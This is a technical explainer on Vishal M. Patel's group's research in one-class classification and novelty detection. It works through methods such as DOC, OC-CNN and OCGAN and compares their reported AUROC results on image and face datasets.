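# Vishal M. Patel's work on one-class classification and novelty detection

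## The problem of learning from a single class

One-class classification is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to a class when only examples of that class are available for training. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled pictures of cats, dogs and trucks, then gives each new picture one of those labels. A one-class classifier learns from the cats alone, then has to tell cats from anything else. The class in the training data is called the known class, and any class that first appears at test time is called a novel class.

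Vishal M. Patel, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, has worked on this problem with a small group of co-authors. Pramuditha Perera and Poojan Oza developed the group's early methods and wrote a 2021 survey of the field with him, and Shao-Yuan Lo worked with him on later studies of robustness. The motivating applications were verifying a phone user's identity, detecting abnormal images (such as one of an oddly built chair), and detecting face spoofing, in which an attacker shows a photograph or mask to a face recogniser.

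In "active authentication", a phone keeps checking its user's identity after the first unlock, for instance with pictures from the front camera. Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, treat this as a one-class task because the phone has only its owner's enrolled data, and privacy makes other users' data hard to obtain. The phone must still reject everyone else, which is difficult with real faces. The group ran its phone experiments on UMDAA-02, a dataset of 48 people who used their phones over two months. Pose, lighting and appearance vary so much in it that pictures of different people sometimes lie close together.

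### Why ordinary training fails

A classifier network turns an image into a feature, which is a vector of numbers, and then into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one image, this is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two or more labels, the network can lower this loss only by learning differences between the classes. If there is only one label, the correct answer never changes, so a network that outputs p = 1 for every image, whether it shows the owner, a stranger or a blank wall, has a loss of −log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

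Perera and Patel note that setting all the weights to zero is enough to reach this useless optimum. When they took AlexNet, an image network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and continued training it on normal chairs alone, the features of normal and abnormal chairs ended up at the same point. A loss that rewards the network for placing the known class's features close together does not prevent this by itself, since identical features satisfy it perfectly. When Perera and Patel trained with only this loss, the filter weights and the output for every input went to zero.

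A one-class method therefore needs something that penalizes giving the same answer for every input. Older methods rely on geometry or on reconstructing the image. Patel's group later added substitutes for the missing classes in its DOC and OC-CNN methods.

### Neighbouring tasks

Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, do not distinguish one-class classification from one-class novelty detection. A novelty detector outputs a score that rises as inputs become less familiar, and applying a threshold to that score makes it a yes-or-no classifier.

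In outlier detection, the training set is an unlabelled mixture of normal and abnormal examples, and the task is to separate them. A phone would face this task if its owner loaded a photo album that included a few pictures of strangers without marking which ones they were. One-class training assumes that every picture shows the owner. Perera and colleagues hold that methods for one task do not apply directly to the other. In practice the distinction is somewhat less strict, because the support vector methods described below tolerate a few abnormal examples in the training set.

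Open-set recognition involves several known classes. For example, a family tablet might need to identify which of four relatives is using it and detect when the user is someone else. With C known classes, the system learns C + 1 decision boundaries, including one that separates the known classes from everything novel. One-class classification is the extreme case, where C equals 1. It is harder in one important respect, because a network trained only on the tablet's owner has no differences between people to learn from. With four relatives, the network can learn features that tell them apart, and those features may also tell strangers apart.

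### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It may belong to a novel class, or it may belong to the known class but look different. A phone that recognizes its owner's face should still accept the owner when a different camera, a dark room, or a painting-like filter changes the picture, even though the result may be far from anything in the training set. It should reject a stranger under the usual office lighting, whose picture may be closer to the training data.

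Other applications need a detector that flags changes of camera, lighting or style. A hospital might well want a warning when scans start to arrive from a new machine, even if the anatomy is ordinary, because nobody has checked its diagnostic software on such scans. The right choice depends on the application and can't be determined from the training images alone. One-class methods mostly don't address this choice. As Perera and colleagues observe, they assume that test images follow the same distribution as the training images, which may not hold in practice.

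Abnormal images fall between the two cases. The Abnormal 1001 dataset contains 1,001 images from six object classes, including chairs, cars and boats, that paid online workers judged to be abnormal. An abnormal chair still belongs to the chair class, so a detector of novel classes need not flag it, but an abnormal-image detector should.

### A plane and a sphere

An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest margin between them. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) adapted this idea to a single class. The method aims to find a simple region, and the user chooses in advance the probability ν that a new example from the training distribution falls outside it. For the phone, ν would be roughly the rate at which it wrongly locks out its owner.

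In this one-class support vector machine, the origin of the coordinate system stands in for the missing second class. The method looks for the plane farthest from the origin that still has most of the training examples on its far side. It accepts an input x when

⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ ≥ b

where Φ maps the input into a new space, w is the direction perpendicular to the plane, b sets the plane's offset from the origin, and the angle brackets denote the inner product.

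Without the mapping Φ, the origin is often an arbitrary choice. A novel class that lies beyond the known class, in the same direction from the origin, would then be accepted. The mapping can prevent this. Users rarely write Φ down and instead choose a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two mapped inputs directly. A common choice is K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width. This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The left side of the acceptance rule then becomes a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples, so an input that resembles none of them scores close to 0 and falls on the origin's side of the plane.

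Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, drew a sphere instead of a plane, and developed the method further in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), whose title gave it its usual name. The idea is to find the smallest sphere that encloses the training data, while allowing a few examples to stay outside at a price. For training examples x₁ to x_N, a centre o and a radius r, the objective is

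minimise r² + λ Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − o‖² ≤ r² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The slack ξᵢ is zero when example i lies inside the sphere. Otherwise, it is the amount by which the example's squared distance from the centre exceeds r². The constant λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that excess. A large λ makes the sphere enclose every example, including a mislabelled picture of someone else, while a small λ lets it shrink around the bulk of the data. The optimality conditions imply that at most 1/λ training examples can lie outside, so with 1,000 pictures of the owner and λ = 0.01, the sphere leaves out no more than 100. At test time, the method accepts an input whose distance from the centre is at most r, and the distance itself can serve as a novelty score.

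The optimisation problems for the plane and the sphere are equivalent if the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, as the one above does. Every mapped input then lies on the surface of one large sphere centred at the origin, and cutting that surface with a plane picks out the same cap as enclosing part of it in a smaller sphere.

Researchers still study both methods. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) recommends the family for learning an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. Their weakness with images is that the result depends on the features that represent the known class, as Oza and Patel (2019) point out in *One-Class Convolutional Neural Network*. If a network gives the owner and a stranger nearly the same features, no plane or sphere can separate them.

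### Scoring by reconstruction

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Writing En for the encoder and De for the decoder, training lowers the reconstruction error

‖x − De(En(x))‖²

over the training images. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. It usually has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the network cannot simply copy its input and has to keep whatever is most useful for rebuilding the images it trains on. No labels enter the loss, and a constant output no longer wins, since it would rebuild almost every picture badly.

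To detect novelty, the user trains the autoencoder on the known class only and scores each new image by its reconstruction error. The approach predates modern image networks. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) proposed it as a way to learn a concept from positive examples, borrowing from a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995) trained an autoencoder on spectra from healthy electric motors. In laboratory tests, the error stayed small for healthy motors and rose for a motor with a fault.

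The motor result supports the method for signals of that kind, but detection relies on an assumption. Japkowicz and colleagues expected the network to reconstruct positive examples accurately and negative ones badly. The loss penalizes errors only on positive examples, so nothing in it stops an autoencoder from reconstructing strangers' faces well too. Perera, Ramesh Nallapati and Bing Xiang tried to fix this problem with OCGAN in 2019.

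### Measuring a detector

All these methods produce a score, and a phone needs a threshold to act on it. Each threshold determines the share of known inputs that the detector accepts and the share of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold. Oza and Patel describe the area under this curve (AUROC) as the most common measure for one-class problems.

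AUROC is also the chance that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three known inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two novel inputs score 0.5 and 0.7. Of the six pairs of one known and one novel input, only the pair with the known input at 0.6 and the novel input at 0.5 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

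That number doesn't show how the detector would behave at a particular threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it rejects both novel inputs but also one of the three known ones. With a threshold of 0.65, it accepts every known input but also one of the two novel ones. The half total error rate, a common measure in biometrics, averages the rates of these two kinds of error at a chosen threshold. It is 0.17 at the lower threshold and 0.25 at the higher. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, which makes methods easy to compare, but a phone has to run at one threshold, and its maker has to choose it without any pictures of the people the phone should keep out.

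Researchers usually test one-class methods on datasets built for ordinary classification. In a one-versus-rest test, they take each class in turn as the known class, train a detector only on that class's training images, and then score the test images of every class, counting the other classes as novel. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this produces ten detectors. Each is tested on 1,000 known and 9,000 novel images, and the main result is the average of the ten AUROCs. The phone experiments use the same method, with people in place of object classes.

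The design is easy to run and repeat, but all the images come from one collection and share one style of framing, so it tests the detection of novel classes and not of changes in camera or lighting. The average also mixes easy and hard comparisons. For a detector trained on cars, a frog is much easier to recognize as novel than a truck. The test was still difficult for the methods of its day. When Perera and Patel developed DOC, they cited AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65 on CIFAR10 for recent methods trained on the known class alone.

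## Two methods built on pre-trained features, 2018–2019

A network trained to distinguish ImageNet's thousand kinds of object also produces useful features for many other things. The group's Deep One-class Classification (DOC) and one-class convolutional neural network (OC-CNN) methods both start from such a network and adjust its last layers to suit the known class. The danger, as described above, is that the network ends up giving every image the same feature. To guard against this, DOC continues to train on labelled photographs of other things, while OC-CNN uses random noise.

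### Compactness and descriptiveness in DOC

Perera and Patel released DOC as a preprint in January 2018 and published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2019. They wanted features that were both compact (similar for images of the same class) and descriptive (different for images of different classes). Features taken straight from a pre-trained network are usually descriptive, but the network hasn't been trained to make them compact for the target class.

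Perera and Patel tried training an ordinary two-class classifier, with normal chairs as one class and ImageNet photographs as the other. They found that normal and abnormal chairs still received similar features. An abnormal chair looks far more like a normal chair than like most of ImageNet, so training did not require the network to separate the two kinds of chair.

DOC keeps the ImageNet labels instead of merging them into one class. Two copies of the network run side by side and share all their weights. At each step, one copy receives a batch from the reference dataset and computes the usual cross-entropy on its labels, which Perera and Patel call the descriptiveness loss, l_D. The other copy receives a batch from the known class and computes how widely its outputs are spread, the compactness loss l_C. Training lowers

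l = l_D + λ l_C

with λ = 0.1. A change that pulls the phone owner's pictures together therefore has a cost if it also makes teapots harder to tell from violins. Only the last four layers change, and training stops after 700 steps.

For a batch of n outputs x₁ to x_n, each a vector of k numbers, the compactness loss is

l_C = (1/nk) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mᵢ‖²

where mᵢ is the mean of the other n − 1 outputs. Suppose that three images produce the one-dimensional outputs 1, 2 and 3. The outputs other than 1 average 2.5, which gives a squared distance of 2.25. The outputs other than 2 average exactly 2, which gives 0, and those other than 3 average 1.5, which gives 2.25 again. The sum is 4.5, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.5. For a fixed batch size, the loss is always the variance of the batch times a constant.

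Dividing the three outputs by ten lowers the loss to 0.015 but makes the images no easier to tell from anything else. If compactness is the only loss, training can keep lowering it by shrinking the outputs to zero, which is the collapse described earlier. In Perera and Patel's formula, this happens when λ is so large that l_D has almost no effect. They describe it as the case λ = 0, but that setting removes the compactness loss and leaves an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

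After training, DOC picks 40 images of the known class at random and stores their features as templates. The novelty score of a new image is the distance from its feature to the nearest template. Some classes need few templates. Going from one template to 40 raised the AUROC only from 0.987 to 0.988 for American flags, but from 0.762 to 0.823 for one phone user.

### What DOC scored

Perera and Patel tested DOC on three collections. For 1001 Abnormal Objects, they trained on normal images of each of the six object classes from the PASCAL photo collection and tested whether DOC could pick out the abnormal ones. For Caltech 256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes, they treated each of 40 classes in turn as known and the other 255 as novel. For the UMDAA-02 phone faces, they did the same with 13 users. They trained on half of the known images and used equal numbers of known and novel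 images in each test. The reference dataset was ImageNet's validation set.

These are the average AUROCs with VGG16, a deeper network than AlexNet. All three columns use nearest-neighbour scoring.

| Test | Plain VGG16 features | Two-class training against ImageNet | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 Abnormal Objects | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.956 |
| Caltech 256 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.981 |
| UMDAA-02 faces | 0.748 | 0.687 | 0.810 |

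On Caltech 256, DOC cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 10% to 2%. On faces, it cut that share only from 25% to 19%, so in almost a fifth of pairs a stranger's photo still scored as more like the owner than the owner's own photo did. Two-class training made the face results worse than no training, presumably because ImageNet's objects are a poor substitute for other people's faces. The result on abnormal objects may be inflated, because the normal and abnormal images come from different collections and a detector could gain some of its score by detecting differences in photographic style.

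DOC also did worse with other reference datasets. When Perera and Patel replaced ImageNet with Places365, a collection of scenes, the AUROC on abnormal objects fell from 0.956 to 0.918. With Oxford Flowers 102, a collection of flower species, it fell to 0.930. They attribute ImageNet's advantage to its many varied classes. However, they changed the pre-trained network along with the reference dataset, and the AUROC of the plain features also fell, from 0.847 to 0.809 with Places365 and 0.828 with the flowers. DOC improved on the plain features by 0.109 with both ImageNet and Places365 and by 0.102 with the flowers, so most of the drop was already present in the features before DOC's own training began.

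### How novel the novel classes were

ImageNet and Caltech 256 share many object classes. Perera and Patel removed those classes from the reference dataset before they trained DOC, but they started from the weights of a network trained on all of ImageNet. They advise against pre-training on only part of the reference dataset, because the network would generalize poorly.

A shared class was therefore novel only in the sense that DOC used no pictures of it while learning the known class. The underlying network had already trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the shared class and learned to tell them from other objects. The score of 0.981 is good evidence that DOC can adapt features already learned from everyday objects to a one-class task, but weaker evidence of how it performs on objects absent from the network's earlier training.

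*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) describes this as a common, unsolved issue in novelty detection. One way to measure the effect is to pre-train a second network without the overlapping classes. For an unseen class of desk chairs, that study removed desks and three kinds of chair from ImageNet. The face experiment largely avoids the problem, since ImageNet's labels are for kinds of object, not individual people. DOC also has its lowest score there, although the variation in pose and lighting would make the task hard anyway.

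### Whether DOC needs the reference dataset

In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) object to keeping about 50,000 labelled ImageNet images just to prevent collapse. They also argue that training on two tasks at once may reduce accuracy on novelty detection, the only task of interest.

Their simplest alternative is to train a pre-trained network on compactness alone and stop early, for example after 15 passes through the CIFAR10 training data. This can work because the features take time to collapse. Early in training, all the features move towards the centre of the known class, but those of the known class move faster, so novel images become farther away relative to the known class. The features of novel images collapse into the centre only later.

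PANDA reached an AUROC of 0.962 on CIFAR10, against 0.901 for the best earlier method that Reiss and colleagues cite. PANDA used a newer network than DOC, so this result doesn't establish which training method is better. PANDA shows that a detector can avoid collapse without continued training on labelled photographs, although it still depends on ImageNet for its starting features.

### Noise in place of the missing class

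Oza and Patel published OC-CNN in December 2018. The one-class support vector machine uses the origin in place of the missing class, and OC-CNN applies this idea to train both the features and the boundary.

A pre-trained network without its final layer turns a batch of 64 images of the known class into 64 features. OC-CNN adds 64 vectors of random noise, drawing each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.01, so that the noise lies close to the origin of feature space. A small classifier receives all 128 vectors and outputs the probability p that a vector came from an image. Training lowers the cross-entropy

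−(1/2K) Σⱼ [yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

where K is 64, and yⱼ is 1 for an image and 0 for noise. The convolution layers, which detect local patterns, keep their pre-trained weights. Training changes only the classifier and the fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into a feature. At test time, a low p marks an image as novel.

Always answering "image" no longer works, because the loss on the noise vectors grows without limit as p approaches 1. The best constant answer, p = 0.5, has a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), and a classifier that separates the images from the noise has a lower loss.

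Oza and Patel tested the method on abnormal objects, UMDAA-02 faces and FounderType-200, a collection of Chinese characters in 200 fonts. In the font test, they used each of the first 100 fonts in turn as the known class and the other 100 as novel classes. The AUROCs with VGG16 were as follows.

| Test | One-class support vector machine | Support vector data description | OC-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
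| Abnormal objects | 0.648 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| UMDAA-02 faces | 0.583 | 0.642 | 0.735 |
| FounderType-200 | 0.749 | 0.889 | 0.929 |

Two further results indicate that the improvement came from how training changed the features. An ordinary support vector machine, trained to separate unaltered VGG16 features from the same noise, scored only 0.642 on abnormal objects, so the noise was of no use as a second class when the features were fixed. When Oza and Patel instead ran a one-class support vector machine on the features that OC-CNN had learned, its score rose from 0.648 to 0.846.

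### Why the noise should help

It is not obvious why that training helps with novel images, because the loss involves only known images and noise. Nothing in it moves a stranger's face towards the noise. If the fully connected layers learned to send every image, the owner's or anyone else's, to a single point far from the origin, the classifier could separate that point from the noise almost perfectly and the loss would approach zero. The features could therefore still collapse onto almost any point other than the origin, where the noise prevents it.

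The pre-trained features probably make the difference. They already differ between images, and the frozen convolution layers preserve many of those differences. Training may then strengthen the patterns common in the known class, so that an image without them produces a weaker response and lands closer to the noise. But if the owner and a stranger have nearly the same pre-trained features, training will tend to push both away from the noise.

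Oza and Patel (2019) addressed this weakness in later work on phones, *Active Authentication using an Autoencoder regularized CNN-based One-Class Classifier*, by adding a decoder that has to rebuild the face from its feature. The decoder cannot rebuild different faces from the same constant feature. On UMDAA-02, adding it raised the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.846 with VGG16, and from 0.639 to 0.895 with VGGFace, a network pre-trained on faces. VGGFace did worse than VGG16 without the decoder and better with it, perhaps because training against noise alone had thrown away some of what VGGFace had learned about faces.

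Face spoofing is harder for this approach because the genuine and fake images can show the same person. Baweja, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection*, argue that noise at the origin suits novel images that look clearly different, but is too far from both genuine and fake faces. On Replay-Attack, a dataset of photo and video attacks, the average of the two error rates was 36.0% for OC-CNN and 31.1% for a one-class support vector machine. OC-CNN did better on the other three datasets.

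Baweja and colleagues then centred the noise on a running average of the genuine features, and the error on Replay-Attack fell by about 15 percentage points to 20.7%. They credit the position of the noise, but their method also includes a loss that pulls the genuine features together. Without that loss, the error was 32.9%, so moving the noise alone accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points. The added loss sums the squared distances between all pairs of features in a batch, which is DOC's compactness loss up to a constant factor. Much of the improvement therefore depended on combining OC-CNN's noise with DOC's compactness loss.

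Pre-training also explains why OC-CNN has been classified in two ways. Oza and Patel say that OC-CNN, unlike DOC, uses no negative data. In the 2021 survey, Perera and colleagues list it under "Positive + OOD" because its feature extractor was pre-trained on a reference dataset. Oza and Patel's description is accurate for the one-class training itself, and needing no negative data at that stage is a practical advantage on a phone, which doesn't have to store thousands of ImageNet photographs. The survey's label describes the whole system more accurately, since the features came from more than a million labelled images.

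### One baseline with two scores

On abnormal objects, DOC's published AUROC is 0.956 and OC-CNN's is 0.842, but these scores don't establish that DOC is better, because the two papers report different results for the same baseline. A one-class support vector machine on VGG16 features scored 0.847 in the DOC paper and 0.648 in the OC-CNN paper. That difference is larger than DOC's gain over plain features. If the scores were comparable across papers, the DOC paper's baseline, which involves no feature training, would slightly beat OC-CNN. On the UMDAA-02 faces, the same baseline scored 0.751 in one paper and 0.583 in the other.

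The images were probably not the same. Oza and Patel aligned theirs to centre each object and leave little background, a step that Perera and Patel do not describe. If the backgrounds helped distinguish the normal collection from the abnormal one, removing them would lower the score. For the faces, Perera and Patel trained on half of each user's images and averaged over 13 users, while Oza and Patel trained on 80% and averaged over all users. The OC-CNN face tests also had many more novel images than known ones, but this should not shift the average AUROC, which depends on pairs of images rather than the number of each kind.

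The settings of the support vector machine may matter more. Oza and Patel don't report its kernel or the value of ν, but their results suggest that these had a large effect. On the same VGG16 features, support vector data description scored 0.803, a difference of 0.155. The two methods are equivalent with the usual Gaussian kernel and matching settings, so this difference suggests that Oza and Patel used different kernels or very different settings for them.

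The DOC paper also reports the same average, 0.847, and the same standard deviation, 0.074, for its nearest-neighbour and support vector machine baselines on abnormal objects. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The corresponding face results are 0.748 and 0.751, so a copying error would not explain the disagreement on faces. A proper comparison of DOC with OC-CNN would require running both on the same images and splits, with equally well-tuned baselines.

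### Several known classes

*Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (Perera and Patel, 2019) extended the use of a reference dataset to problems with several known classes, such as a set of dog breeds. Cross-entropy then has no trivial solution, but it has another weakness, because it depends only on the differences between class scores. If the correct breed scores −4 and the only other breed scores −9, the correct breed gets a probability of 0.993 and the loss is close to zero. A detector that accepts only high scores would still reject the dog as novel.

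Their "membership loss" judges each score separately. It converts score fᵢ to a value σ(fᵢ) between 0 and 1, and for an image of class y among c classes it equals

[1 − σ(f_y)]² + (λ/(c − 1)) Σ_{i≠y} σ(fᵢ)²

with λ = 5. For the dog above, σ(−4) is only 0.018, so the loss is about 0.96 and training pushes the correct score up. The network also learns to classify the reference dataset at the same time, through a separate final layer. This gives it filters that respond to many other kinds of object and count as evidence against every known class. At test time, the detector calls an image novel if its highest score for any known class is below a threshold.

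With half of each dataset's classes treated as known, the VGG16 version reached an AUROC of 0.869 on Caltech 256 (compared with 0.848 for the best competing method), 0.958 on birds (0.935), 0.825 on dogs (0.780) and 0.893 on fonts (0.870). In a separate test on Caltech 256, ordinary training scored 0.854. Adding either the membership loss or the reference dataset raised this by only about 0.01, while adding both raised it to 0.906.

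The two Caltech 256 results, 0.869 and 0.906, differ because Perera and Patel used Places365 as the reference dataset for the first and ImageNet for the second. Training on ImageNet may produce more varied filters, but ImageNet also contains many of the object classes that the test treats as novel. The dog test has the same overlap, since its images are a subset of ImageNet, which supplied both the starting weights and the reference dataset.

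## OCGAN and the limits of reconstruction error, 2019

Pramuditha Perera developed *OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) during an internship at Amazon's AWS AI while at Johns Hopkins. Patel is not an author, but the 2021 survey he wrote with Perera and Oza presents the method.

DOC and OC-CNN start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. OCGAN trains an autoencoder from scratch on the known class and uses no reference dataset. Its networks therefore can't have been trained on the novel classes, but they have to learn all their image features from a single class.

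### An autoencoder that rebuilds the wrong digits

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang trained an ordinary autoencoder on the 8s from MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. It also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s with low error, so a detector would tend to accept them as 8s. The problem is smaller when the known class has a simple shape. In the paper's results, a baseline autoencoder has an AUROC of 0.999 with 1 as the known class but only 0.740 with 8.

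An autoencoder trained on 8s can also reconstruct a 1 well, because some codes that no training image uses decode to something like a 1. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang found such codes by moving gradually from the code of one 8 to the code of another and decoding the points in between. If the encoder sends a real 1 to one of these codes, the decoder returns it almost unchanged.

Such codes can also lie far from the training data, as Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Suppose every training example lies on the diagonal of a graph, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A linear autoencoder can store each point as one number, its position along the diagonal, and it will then rebuild (1000, 1000) perfectly too.

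Bouman and Heskes found a similar fault in an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its latent space for such failures and decoded a point outside the region occupied by the training images. The resulting image resembled no particular digit, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Because they constructed the image deliberately and the fault did not appear in every training run, the example doesn't show how often natural images would escape detection. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, still lists the good reconstruction of out-of-distribution inputs as a limitation of autoencoders.

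### Making every code decode to the known class

OCGAN is designed to make every latent code decode to an image of the known class. If a model trained on 8s decodes every code to an 8, it will reconstruct a 1 as an 8, and the reconstruction error should be high.

The core of the method is a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with added random noise and has to rebuild the clean version. With n for the noise, which has a variance of 0.2, the loss is

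l_MSE = ‖x − De(En(x + n))‖²

The encoder ends in a tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A code of d numbers therefore lies in the box (−1, 1)^d, and training can draw random codes from the whole box.

The bound is not enough if the 8s occupy only one corner, because codes elsewhere in the box could still decode to a 1. OCGAN therefore trains a "latent discriminator", D_l, to distinguish the codes of known images from random codes spread evenly over the box. Its loss is

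l_latent = −(E[log D_l(s)] + E[log(1 − D_l(En(x + n)))])

where s is a random code and E denotes an average. Training the discriminator lowers this loss, while training the encoder raises it. If the encoder succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time, which gives a loss of 2 log 2 (about 1.39). The codes of the 8s then fill the box evenly.

A "visual discriminator", D_v, applies the same pressure to images. It learns to distinguish real images of the known class from those that the decoder makes out of random codes:

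l_visual = −(E[log D_v(x)] + E[log(1 − D_v(De(s)))])

The decoder is trained to raise this loss, so it should learn to turn random codes into convincing 8s. A generative adversarial network, the "GAN" in the method's name, combines a network that makes images with a discriminator that evaluates them.

When Perera, Nallapati and Xiang trained these three parts on the digit 9, most random codes decoded to a 9, but a few produced other shapes, including one like a 0. Shorter codes would make such failures less likely, but they would lose detail that the decoder needs to rebuild the known class. OCGAN instead adds a classifier that learns to separate rebuilt images of the known class from images decoded from random codes. The classifier's gradient then guides a search for codes that decode badly. In one example, the search changed a code that decoded to a 2 into one that decoded to something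 like a 7.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Update the classifier and keep the other networks fixed.
2. Update both discriminators, using known images and random codes.
3. Keep every network fixed and move the random codes by five gradient steps.
4. Update the encoder and decoder to lower 10 l_MSE + l_visual + l_latent, using the moved codes. The labels in both discriminator losses are now the other way round, so a lower total means that the discriminators are doing worse.

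Perera, Nallapati and Xiang did not use the moved codes to train the discriminators, because they thought poor examples would hinder the training. They started the search only once the decoder was producing reasonable images.

Published accounts differ on what the search looks for. The text of the OCGAN paper describes a search for codes whose images the classifier confidently places outside the known class. In the 2021 survey, Perera and colleagues describe a search for codes that may fool the classifier, which suggests images that it mistakes for the known class. The OCGAN paper's pseudocode is closer to the survey, since it gives the codes being adjusted the label for "real", and lowering the resulting loss would lead to images that already look right. The description in the OCGAN paper's text makes more sense, because a code that already decodes to a good 8 gives the decoder little to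 correct.

### Scores on digits and photographs

The main rival in the OCGAN experiments was Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of support vector data description from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), *Deep One-Class Classification*. Deep SVDD trains a network F to place the features of the known class close to a centre o. In its simpler form, the loss is

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − o‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖θₗ‖²

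where θₗ stands for the weights of layer l. This is close to DOC's compactness loss without the reference dataset, so it needs another defence against collapse. Ruff and colleagues fix the centre at the average output of the untrained network. They also remove the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, because a network with biases could set its weights to zero and still output o for every image.

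The table lists average AUROCs from one-versus-rest tests on the datasets' standard splits. A variational autoencoder represents each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.951 | 0.586 |
| Autoencoder baseline | 0.877 | 0.536 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.970 | 0.583 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |
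| OCGAN | 0.975 | 0.657 |

OCGAN has a small lead on MNIST, putting 2.5% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 3.0% for the variational autoencoder. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang write that it had the best score on nine of the ten digits, but their table shows it best or tied for best on only eight, with ties on 1 and 8. Another method did better on 2 and on 6.

On CIFAR10, OCGAN's AUROC ranged from 0.531 for cars, barely better than guessing, to 0.820 for ships. It outscored every other method only on cats and ships. Deep SVDD scored much higher on trucks (0.731 against 0.554) and cars (0.659 against 0.531), and also did better on dogs and horses. OCGAN's lead of 0.009 in average AUROC is therefore little help in choosing a method for a particular class.

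A separate set of tests used 80% of the known images for training and equal numbers of known and novel images for testing. OCGAN scored 0.977 on MNIST and 0.995 on COIL100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.932 and 0.968. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, OCGAN scored 0.924. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang report a gain of over 2 points, measured against a method that scored 0.901. An older autoencoder in the same table scored 0.908, which reduces the gain to 1.6 points.

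### How much the added networks contribute

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang also trained partial versions of OCGAN on MNIST. The autoencoder alone scored 0.957. Adding the latent discriminator raised the score to 0.959, then the visual discriminator raised it to 0.971, and the classifier and its search raised it to 0.975. About two-thirds of the total gain of 0.018 came with the visual discriminator.

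The bare autoencoder scores 0.957, which beats Deep SVDD and is 0.080 above the 0.877 listed for the autoencoder baseline. That 0.080 difference is more than four times the gain from all the added networks, so architecture, noise or other training choices presumably account for most of OCGAN's advantage over the baseline. A fair test of the central idea has to start from 0.957. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tanh bound, and there is no equivalent breakdown for CIFAR10, where the added networks would have had far more room to help.

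An independent implementation gives some support to the search for bad codes. Jihun Yi's *Tensorflow Implementation of OCGAN* (published under the username nuclearboy95) directs the search toward images that the classifier rates as outside the known class. Yi's average AUROC on MNIST is 0.960 with the search and 0.948 without it. The search helped on eight of the ten digits, most on 5, where AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.961. Each digit was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

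Yi's average of 0.960 is well below the published 0.975 and hardly better than the original paper's bare autoencoder. The gap doesn't clearly show a failure to replicate, because the set-ups differ. Yi's codes contain 288 numbers, while the example command in the code that Perera, Nallapati and Xiang released uses 16. Yi also added almost no noise to the images, trained a plain autoencoder for the first 20 of 50 passes through the data, and tested on only about 6,000 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

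The novelty score may differ as well. Yi used the plain reconstruction error, or pixel error. The original test script prints AUROCs for four scores, one a pixel error and the other three discriminator outputs. Perera, Nallapati and Xiang argue in terms of pixel error but don't specify which score produced their tables.

### Can training cover the latent space?

In the 2021 survey, Perera and colleagues write that after training converges, every code is "guaranteed" to produce an image of the known class. Training can't guarantee this. Cutting each coordinate of a 16-number code into four equal parts divides the box into 4¹⁶ cells, about 4.3 billion, and training can sample only a small fraction of them. For the rest, it has to rely on the decoder producing similar images from neighbouring codes. The visual discriminator's loss is also an average over random codes, so a small region that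 decodes to a 0 barely changes it.

In the OCGAN paper, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang acknowledge that they can't sample every region of the latent space, which is why they added the search. But five steps from a random starting point can still miss a gap, and the classifier that guides the search was not trained on real examples of a novel class. OCGAN makes it less likely that some code will reconstruct a 1 well, and the MNIST results suggest that this helps, but it doesn't rule such codes out.

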